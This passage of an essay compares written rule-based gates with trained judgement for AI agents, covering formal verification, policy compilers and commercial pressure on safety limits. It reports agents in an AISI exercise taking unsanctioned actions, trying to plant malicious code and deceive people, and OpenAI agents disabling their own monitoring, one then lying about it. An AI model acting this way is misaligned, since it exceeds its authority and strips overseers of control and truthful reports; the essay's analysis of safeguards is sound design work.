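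A single persuasive message can do harm if it reaches the wrong person, so persuasion doesn't average out in this way. Dickson points out that a chatbot's developer can't know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech. A true statement or an authentic photograph can also mislead people out of context, so a gate that checked every fact would still miss some of the harm.

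Gates can limit dangerous research more than its place in the table suggests. They can't check whether an agent's idea is dangerous, but the agent has to buy chemicals, book equipment and send data to get much done, and people can write rules for all of those actions. Persuasion has no comparable actions to write rules for, because the harm comes from the words the agent is there to produce.

### Trained judgement as the alternative

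Because rules can't cover every situation, some people would rely more on the model's own judgement. In January 2026, Anthropic revised its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave. *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company wants Claude to understand its reasons, because people can apply rules badly in situations that nobody anticipated. *Claude's constitution* compares this approach to trusting experienced senior professionals to use their judgement instead of following rigid checklists.

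A good pharmacist would notice the second dose of paracetamol, ask about allergies if the record looked incomplete, and phone the doctor about the dying patient instead of just refusing the prescription. A model with similar judgement could catch all four kinds of failure. It might also recognise a harm that nobody had thought of, which no list of rules can do.

OpenAI gives a similar reason for updating its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. But Mowshowitz thinks the Spec still consists of rules for action, while Anthropic's document emphasises character. The Spec also warns against too much independence. A model that takes instructions too literally will fail in cases nobody foresaw, but one that privately decides what people "really" want replaces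 their judgement with its own. For example, a model can tell a user that they may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't decide for them.

The Spec applies the same approach to instructions from the companies that use the model. In Tom's case, the agent should presumably tell the airline's staff that he may deserve an exception, rather than grant one itself because it thinks the airline would agree on reflection.

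The main objection to relying on a model's judgement is that its mistakes can go unnoticed. If a rule-based gate wrongly allows a payment, an auditor can rerun the rule on the same records and find the error. A model's bad decision may look just like its good ones, the explanation it gives may not be the real cause, and nobody can prove that it will judge the next case well. Ammann notes that it isn't clear how a written constitution translates into behaviour, while a formal specification is at least explicit enough for other people to audit. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

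Both companies also keep some fixed boundaries. Anthropic reserves its "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour, because fixed rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test. One of them forbids giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out "red-line principles" about human safety and human rights, which the 2026 update left unchanged, according to Mowshowitz. Most of OpenAI's other rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

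These boundaries aren't gates, though, because a document can't block anything. The companies train their models to respect the boundaries, and usually add filters that look for dangerous requests. Those filters are often trained models too, since people can name "meaningful help with a bioweapons attack" but can't define it as a condition on a database. Preventing harms like that therefore depends largely on trained judgement, but a daily payment limit can be written as a formal rule and should be.

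### Would written limits have stopped the 2026 incidents?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive people. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

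Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which acted outside its task in about a fifth of its 43 runs. That rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task.

The incident is evidence against relying on trained judgement alone. AISI hadn't specifically told the agents not to use the internet this way or deceive people, because such instructions hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

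It would have been very hard to write a formal rule against deceiving people. But AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and a much cruder rule could have let them fetch files from approved sites while forbidding them to post or upload anything. Nobody would have had to imagine an agent lying to a stranger to write that rule. It's easy to think of in hindsight, but AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind.

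The rule would also work whatever the agent believed. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world rather than in a fictional test. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's updated Spec requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation. That instruction may help, but unlike a network control, it relies on the model to follow it.

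In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls the AISI case an "authority failure". The agents stayed inside the sandbox, an isolated environment AISI had built, but they could do more than their task required. Bhushan contrasts this with a "containment failure", in which agents defeat the controls around them, as OpenAI's agents did in a separate 2026 incident affecting the AI company Hugging Face. Better rules can prevent an authority failure, but a containment failure also calls for stronger enforcement, because the agents have already got past the existing limits.

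To prevent authority failures, Bhushan recommends checking each action against the task and the chain of people and agents who delegated it. Each delegation should narrow the authority. If a manager asks an agent to check March's invoices, and that agent passes half of them to another, the second agent should be able to read only its half. This is easy to enforce because the task translates directly into permissions. A task like "Solve this security challenge" is much harder to translate because nobody knows in advance what access the solution will need.

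OpenAI reported two incidents in October 2026 in which its AI agents weakened its own safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and treated that as a reason to turn off alerts to the security team. The other, while moving a program to a new system, removed its connection to the monitor and then falsely told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

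Here the agents did use their judgement, and it was wrong. OpenAI could easily have protected the alerts with a written limit that forbids agents to change any monitoring setting, whatever their other instructions. The second case is harder, because the connection to the monitor was part of the program that the agent had to rewrite. A gate could block the new version until the monitor had received a test signal from it. That would have caught the missing connection without relying on the agent's answer, which was false. It wouldn't catch a version that sent the test signal and nothing else. OpenAI could reduce that risk by running the monitor outside the program, on a system that the agent can't edit.

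## Whether AI can write and check the rules

A rule that stops an agent from changing its own monitoring takes only a few lines, but a company needs many such rules, and people have had to write, test and maintain them all. Proving anything about the rules used to take even more work. If AI can take over this work, written decision layers would lose their biggest disadvantage.

### What a proof used to cost

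The usual example of how much work verification takes is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may do). Verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives a smaller example, the CompCert compiler, which took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof.

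Language models can now do much of this work, because a program called a proof checker can test every step of the proofs they write. If a step fails, the model tries again. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs and watch for crashes. The team turned the tests into statements that a program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A proof can cover all of these inputs, which are too many to test individually, since there are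 about 10²⁴ possible inputs of ten bytes alone.

Claude proved 239 of these statements in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A Russian report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process.

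The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. They cover only the parts of each library that the chosen tests reach. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof about a complete program on x86, a type of chip that is much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model.

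Most importantly, the 239 statements don't describe what the libraries are for. An image library that turned every photograph black would satisfy them if it never crashed. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what a detailed specification describes, which is a much stronger result. Comparing 20 person-years with a few weeks therefore exaggerates how much the effort needed for verification has fallen.

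Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* offers a closer comparison because it describes a property that resembles a payment limit. Category works on blockchain software, and it proved that any transaction its system accepts can pay its own fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. Category now expects that AI agents could do more than 95% of it, which would leave about a day of human work.

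### From a policy document to a gate

An airline's gate needs correct rules more than it needs difficult proofs. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi describe a compiler that turns a written policy into a gate:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It can only complete the phrase "block when…" with a condition from a fixed list. The compiler repeats this step five times.
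3. Ordinary code compares each candidate rule with the descriptions of the agent's tools. It repairs or rejects defective candidates, then keeps those that a majority of the five attempts produced.
4. Ordinary code writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

The finished gate doesn't call a model. It takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent can't get a change through by claiming the customer agreed to it.

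The third step was essential. The retail policy requires the agent to identify each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the only two that could identify a customer, until the customer had been identified. The compiler detected this circular dependency and exempted those two tools.

Yu, Kim and Choi counted the structural defects in all the candidates:

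| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands consent for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The rule depends on a detail that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| All structural defects | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

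Most of the sound candidates were duplicates, which left the compiler with ten airline rules and five retail rules. In a separate test without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't work. A larger commercial model made fewer of these mistakes, but 6 of its 91 candidates depended on inputs the tool didn't accept, and another rule would have permanently blocked every airline tool.

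With the gate in place, the share of the agent's changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% at the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% at the retailer. The starting figures are high partly because Yu, Kim and Choi read the policy strictly, so each customer "yes" covers only one change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the share with the gate in place falls from 36.8% to 2.6% at the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% at the retailer.

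The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate, but its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. The retail agent's success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%. Chance could explain either difference. The ten compiled airline rules did at least as well as 16 hand-written ones. Compiling the ten rules took 40 calls to a small model on the researchers' own computers. The same job with the commercial model cost $1.02.

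People still had to prepare the list of 34 conditions for the benchmark's three companies and the code that tests whether each one is true. The model only had to connect policy sentences to these existing conditions.

### Rules that work and mean the wrong thing

The structural checks can't detect whether a rule has the right meaning. A telecom policy required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests *when* a bill was overdue, and this rule passed every structural check.

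The compiler caught the faulty rule by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations. This test is useful and easy to run, but it can find only rules that are too strict, not ones that are too loose.

The replay also missed a milder error. The compiler turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule about the tool that changes flights. The agent uses the same tool to change the cabin, which the policy allows, so the gate refused some legitimate upgrades. The gate would also have stopped Tom's upgrade trick, but only by accident. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it.

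At the retailer, 21 of the 40 remaining violations were of two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules, one about which card may receive a refund and the other about exchanging an item for itself. A proof checker would have caught none of them, because the gate enforced the rules it had.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) try to check the rules' meaning as well as their form. One model writes rules in Cedar, a fairly readable language for access rules. Ordinary software then looks for contradictions and rules that have no effect, while a second model judges whether the rules match the original text. If either finds a problem, the first model revises its rules.

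Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. It covered substantially more of the rules than the 23 another team had coded by hand. But in replayed recordings of agents doing ordinary medical tasks, the new rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record.

They present this as evidence of broader coverage, but a hospital might see an agent that can hardly write anything down. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate who the patient is and to get confirmation before it writes. A live agent could do both after a refusal, which a recorded one can't, so the real loss would probably be smaller. The experiment didn't measure that loss because it looked at coverage, not at how many tasks the agents could still finish.

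### Rules that change with experience

Policies also have gaps that nobody notices until an agent is at work. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, let a model revise the rules as those gaps appear, without giving it direct control of the gate:

1. A model turns each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the type of data, the recipient and whether anyone authorised it.
2. The current rules allow or refuse the action. For example, one rule might refuse to send confidential data to anyone outside the company.
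3. When feedback shows that a decision was wrong, a model proposes a change to the rules.
4. A deterministic verifier rejects changes that are malformed or that make two rules conflict.
5. A new rule takes effect only once enough cases support it, and stops applying if later feedback contradicts it.

Two rules *r* and *r*′, with decisions *d* and *d*′, conflict if

*d* ≠ *d*′ and Scope(*r*) ∩ Scope(*r*′) ≠ ∅.

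In other words, the two rules give opposite answers, and at least one possible action falls under both. Suppose the airline has a rule that refuses flight changes on basic economy tickets, and a model proposes another that allows flight changes after a death in the family. The verifier would reject the proposal and could give a case like Tom's as the reason. This is an advantage over a plain-language policy, where the contradiction could go unnoticed until Tom called. But the verifier can't decide which rule should take precedence.

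On three safety benchmarks, VEPA classified the actions its active rules covered more accurately than guards that rely on a model's judgement or on written notes from past cases. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantees apply only after a model has filled in the record. If the model wrongly lists an outsider as an employee, the rule will allow the email.

Waiting for evidence makes sense for common mistakes, since it stops one strange case from changing the policy. It works much less well for rare disasters, because a company can't wait for several of them before it activates a rule, so people would still have to write those rules in advance.

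### Who reviews the rules?

Somebody should read the statements being proved, even if nobody needs to read all 180 million lines of proof. Much of the human work now seems to go into these statements. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes an attempt to verify a result from a cryptography paper. The main human bottleneck was producing definitions and theorem statements that people could audit, which was harder than writing the proofs. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and the team spent most of its time making them clear.

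Drawing on their work at a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions. They think formalising code is an excellent way to find bugs, even if the finished proof doesn't settle whether the code is correct.

Models are already fairly good at writing specifications for small programs. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research, reports a test in which Claude's specifications were arguably valid for 98.8% of problems, though the benchmark's stricter scoring accepted only 81.3%. Company policies are probably harder to specify than programming exercises, which usually come with clear requirements.

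The gate policies of Sankar and colleagues had 45 rules. Even if each rule independently had a 98.8% chance of being right, the chance that all 45 were right would be only about 58%. But a person who spent five minutes on each rule could review them all in less than four hours.

A full plan library is much harder to check. In the earlier example of an airline with 100,000 kinds of request, covering 90% of requests took about 30,000 plans. At the same error rate, 360 of those plans would be wrong. Reading all 30,000 would take 2,500 hours, which is still far less work than writing them by hand. The airline could start with the 1,000 most common plans, which cover 62% of requests and would take about 83 hours to read.

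If nobody reviewed the rest, the written agent might lose its main advantage. The break-even case assumed that it never does harm. If wrong plans were spread evenly across requests and a tenth of them caused harm, the written agent would do harm in about 1.2 of every 1,000 tasks it handled, slightly more than the learned agent's one in 1,000.

*Updates* (2026) describes one way to share the work, a public registry of AI-written proofs called VibeRegistry. It checks the proofs automatically and lets human experts sign off on the specifications. This should work well for theorems and common software libraries, which many people use. But an airline's refund policy belongs to one company, so its own staff would have to sign off on it.

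Reviewers also need to know what a proof covers. *Who watches the watchers* describes a test of a compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. The test found no memory errors in the proved code but found one in the software that runs it. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, discusses a bug in another system, whose developers had announced that its core components were formally verified. The verification had established strong properties for only some parts of the system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean many different things.

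### Shared blind spots

Having another model review the rules would save more labour, but the second model may miss the same things as the first, and so may the agent behind the gate. Suppose the model that writes the rules overlooks 10% of dangerous situations, and the agent would act harmfully in 10% of all dangerous situations. If these failures are independent, a harmful action gets through in 1% of dangerous situations. If the rule-writing model and the agent fail in exactly the same situations, that rises to 10%, because the gate blocks none of the agent's harmful actions.

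None of these studies measured the overlap directly. Yu, Kim and Choi's results suggest there is some, since their small model and the larger commercial one made two of the same kinds of mistake. In several candidates, both models attached the insurance rule for cancellations to an unrelated tool, although they chose different tools.

Using models from different developers should help. When Yu, Kim and Choi asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 160 changes that agents had made, its review exposed two gaps in their hand-written retail rules. But it was a poor judge overall. It disagreed with the rules 77 times about clauses they covered. Thirty of those disagreements were factual mistakes, such as saying a 23-hour-old booking was too old to cancel under the 24-hour rule. Only three pointed to real gaps, and most of the others came from different readings of the policy. A model like this can suggest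 cases for a person to review, but it shouldn't decide them.

Mondl and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to write and judge the rules, while an OpenAI model had drafted the underlying policy. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they could all miss a hazard that people seldom write about. People share blind spots too, and the mistake about basic economy upgrades appeared in both the human and the machine rules.

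A gate can still help when the same model writes the rules and acts as the agent. The model writes the rules in advance, with the policy in front of it and no customer pleading for an exception, so it may avoid mistakes it would make in conversation. This works only if the agent can't edit the rules while it is running. Otherwise it could weaken them, as OpenAI agents did with their own monitoring.

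### Does the bitter lesson favour verification?

Writing proofs with AI combines learning and search, the two methods that Sutton's 2019 essay recommends. A trained model suggests steps, and a checker lets it search through many attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one valid proof. The failed attempts do no harm because the checker rejects them.

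Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to formalize the proof of the theorem. It generated about six billion tokens and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. On this evidence, the bitter lesson is an argument for machine verification and against writing proofs by hand.

Specifications don't benefit in the same way. Fermat's theorem fits in a sentence, and Anthropic could check Claude's formal statement of it against one already in Lean's library, but an airline has no agreed formal statement of what it wants. If 5% of a model's proposed rules are right, and a reviewing model accepts all of those but also 5% of the wrong ones, only about 51% of the accepted rules are right. More attempts produce an accepted rule sooner, but that rule is no more likely to be right.

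Sutton's 2001 essay *Verification, The Key to AI* made a related argument that an AI system can build up reliable knowledge only where it can check that knowledge for itself. A model with a proof checker can check its proofs, but it can't check whether it has the airline's intentions right. People have to keep maintaining that part, as they did with the hand-built knowledge in older AI systems. VEPA partly avoids this by learning from feedback, but somebody still has to judge whether each decision was right.

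Better models also improve the learned agent. In the break-even case, raising the written agent's coverage to 90% lowered its threshold from $3,990 to $990 per harmful error. But if the same progress also cut the learned agent's harm rate to one in 10,000, the threshold would be $9,990.

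## Commercial pressure to loosen or bypass written limits

A company can switch off a gate even when the rule is correct and the gate provably enforces it. The gate causes refusals, delays and complaints every day, while the losses it prevents are rare and might have fallen on someone else.

Short-term accounts can make a gate look like a waste of money even when it is worth keeping. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent handles 100 tasks a day and earns $10 for each success. A gate causes two otherwise successful tasks to fail each day, which costs $7,300 a year. Without the gate, one task in 100,000 would end in a $50,000 loss. The gate prevents 90% of those losses, saving $16,425 a year on average, so it is well worth keeping. But a manager who switches it off has a 72% chance of getting through the first year without a loss it would have prevented. The accounts would then show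 $7,300 of extra income and no added cost. If customers bear two-thirds of each loss, the gate saves the company only $5,475 a year on average, so the company would make more money without it.

A company under commercial pressure can remove a written limit, widen it, or replace a human reviewer with an automatic check. If the company raises its agent's daily payment limit from $5,000 to $10,000, the proof that the agent stays within its limit still works with the new number, but if it removes the limit, that proof no longer applies. An automatic check may be stricter or weaker than the person it replaces.

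### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes two ways Uber had restricted emergency braking.

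The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and the braking system could not prioritize one set of commands if both systems sent them at once.

Uber's own software also waited one second after detecting an emergency that called for hard braking, so that it could confirm the hazard or the person in the driver's seat could take over. Uber used the delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), the NTSB's preliminary report had given a similar reason for disabling emergency braking in general, to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". The final report connects false alarms only with the one-second delay.

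This limit routinely caused false alarms, which were a safety concern as well as uncomfortable. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although the NTSB doesn't say whether unnecessary braking caused any of those crashes.

The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, then waited out its one-second delay. After that it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften a crash it couldn't avoid. The car hit her at 39 mph.

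By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when it recognised the emergency. If it had started braking immediately, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the estimated impact speed falls to about 23 mph. Volvo's system might have prevented the collision. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

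Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to make up for these restrictions. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events. Uber then cut the crew to one, which let it run more test cars. The operator that night was streaming a television show on a phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

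The cut from two people to one is the clearest sign of commercial pressure. Turning off Volvo's brakes is weaker evidence, because the technical conflict was real, though Uber and Volvo were able to solve it. By the time testing resumed nine months later, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority, removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in the car. It reported no increase in false alarms, but its speed limit for testing was now 25 mph instead of 45. Uber could probably have kept Volvo's brakes on from the start with the extra engineering it did after the fatal crash.

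### Permission prompts in coding agents

Uber used a person in place of an automatic check. Companies that make coding agents are now doing the reverse.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier that year, put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests that they check plans much more carefully than repeated requests to run commands.

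By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some commands run without asking permission, and that share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of the rules were broad. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

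In an article about an earlier Anthropic study, The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people give the tool more autonomy as they get used to it.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team plans. A second model checks any action that isn't on a short list of safe ones, and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Claude then tries another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

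Anthropic compared human review with auto mode in a study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone.

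The testers weren't working on their own files, so they may have been less careful than people who are. Anthropic also sells more when customers leave its agent running for hours. But the gap is so large that neither point gives much reason to keep the old prompts. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

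In auto mode, a model decides which actions to block, so auto mode isn't a gate in the strict sense. But the model's instructions contain more than 20 written rules against actions such as turning off logging or sending internal data to outsiders.

The design of auto mode also shows what happens when a company tries to reduce refusals. It has two stages, a fast filter that blocks whenever it is in doubt and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted:

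| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage avoids 810 wrong refusals in every 10,000 ordinary actions, but it lets through about ten more of every 100 dangerous ones. The second figure is rough because it is based on only 52 dangerous cases. The second stage may still be worth using, because many users would turn off a check that blocked one ordinary action in 12. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

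For many users, auto mode is stricter than what they had before. It suspends rules that allow any Python program to run, so those programs are now checked. Narrower rules still apply. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

But auto mode can replace both people and written rules. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-written lists of permitted commands. Those lists were presumably tedious to maintain, much like a plan library. If a learned check is good enough and needs no upkeep, a company has reason to prefer it, even without a guarantee.

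### What developers watch and what they skip

Anthropic's figures record what people click, but not their reasons. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. One said that checking every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast".

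They checked more afterwards, but still took shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others trusted the agent most when they knew least about the subject, because they couldn't judge its work. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because the agents produce more code than anyone can read.

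The same developers kept tight control in some situations. One maintained a list of things the agent must never delete. Another read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system. Several gave agents much more freedom on prototypes, where mistakes do little harm. This is roughly what someone would do if they weighed the effort of checking against the likely harm from mistakes. The study covered only 17 developers, 12 of whom worked for the same company. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it safer to leave the agents unsupervised.

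### Companies that choose tighter limits

Commercial pressure can also favour limits, because an agent's frequent mistakes cost money. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that companies had deployed or were testing with real users. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems between April and November 2025.

Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows. One agent that handles insurance approvals, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary, and then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each task but can't change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, in an isolated environment with strict checks on the results. In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a human stepped in, and 47% for fewer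 than five. Research prototypes ran longer, so teams seem to tighten these limits as they move from experiments to real users.

The teams also restricted what their agents could access or change. One agent investigates faults in live systems and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change anything. Some others have the same permissions as the employee using them, and others can reach a company's systems only through a simplified interface.

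These limits may survive because the delays they add often matter little. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. A programmer at a keyboard notices every permission prompt, but an insurance form that waits overnight for a signature may still be processed faster than it was before.

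These numbers have limitations. Pan and colleagues found many of their participants through professional contacts, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They chose agents that had reached users, so the sample would miss companies whose agents failed, whether under tight limits or without them. The agents also used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3.

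The teams' motives are even more useful for predicting what they will do next. In the survey, 38% of respondents named technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority in development, while 17% named compliance and 3% named governance. If companies use workflows mainly because models are unreliable, the builders' version of the bitter lesson implies that they will drop the workflows as models improve.

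### Salesforce's return to scripts

In late 2025, the customer-management software company Salesforce moved Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, towards written scripts. The Information reported that Salesforce executives had come to trust language models less, and were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on the models.

Salesforce disputes that account. The evidence for it includes a marketing executive's remark, repeated in Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, that the company had "more trust in the LLM a year ago". But Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan that the change was about gaining control, not losing trust. He said that models are still essential for conversation and flexible reasoning, but that they become less consistent as a process gets longer, and that 90% consistency isn't acceptable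 in banking or healthcare. A model that got each step right 90% of the time would complete a five-step process without a mistake only 59% of the time.

The two accounts differ more about attitudes than about the product. In both, Salesforce uses written steps for work it had previously left to a model.

Salesforce doesn't expect written limits on agents to be permanent. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* compares an agent to a new intern, who starts with a script and gradually gets more freedom after proving reliable. It also argues that without the script, a company couldn't "hire" the agent at all.

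According to the essay, Salesforce's own customer-service agent started recommending competitors' software, so the company told it never to mention another company's product. Like the machine-written rules for medical records, the ban blocked too much legitimate work, because the agent couldn't help customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce then replaced the ban with an instruction that the agent act in the customer's best interest while remembering that it represents Salesforce. The new instruction probably works better, but it can't serve as a condition in a gate.

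Later reports don't settle whether Salesforce has begun to loosen its scripts. *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) describes agents that work towards a goal for much longer than a single conversation. *Salesforce deploys new AI agents amid rising AI adoption* (Tredger, 2026) reports that the company starts with an agent built for one job and then gives it more complex work. Both changes give agents more to do, but an agent could still follow a strict script, even over weeks.

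### Limits that competitors can't drop

Salesforce and its rivals can loosen their scripts whenever they like, but when the law requires a limit, no company can gain an advantage by abandoning it first.

Some US stockbrokers used to let fast traders send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's name, without checking them first. Checks take time, and these traders compete over fractions of a second, so a broker that checked orders could lose customers to one that didn't. In 2009 the consultancy Aite Group estimated that this "naked access" accounted for 38% of US share trading.

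In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended the practice by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. A broker must now have automatic controls that reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. This is very close to a gate required by law, and fast automated trading has continued under it. However, the broker sets the limits, which only have to be appropriate, so it has some room to loosen them even though it can't remove the checks.

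Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, showed that a legal duty doesn't guarantee a working check. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight was introducing new code on eight servers on 1 August 2012, but a technician missed one. That server still contained a function Knight no longer used, and the new orders activated it. Over 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

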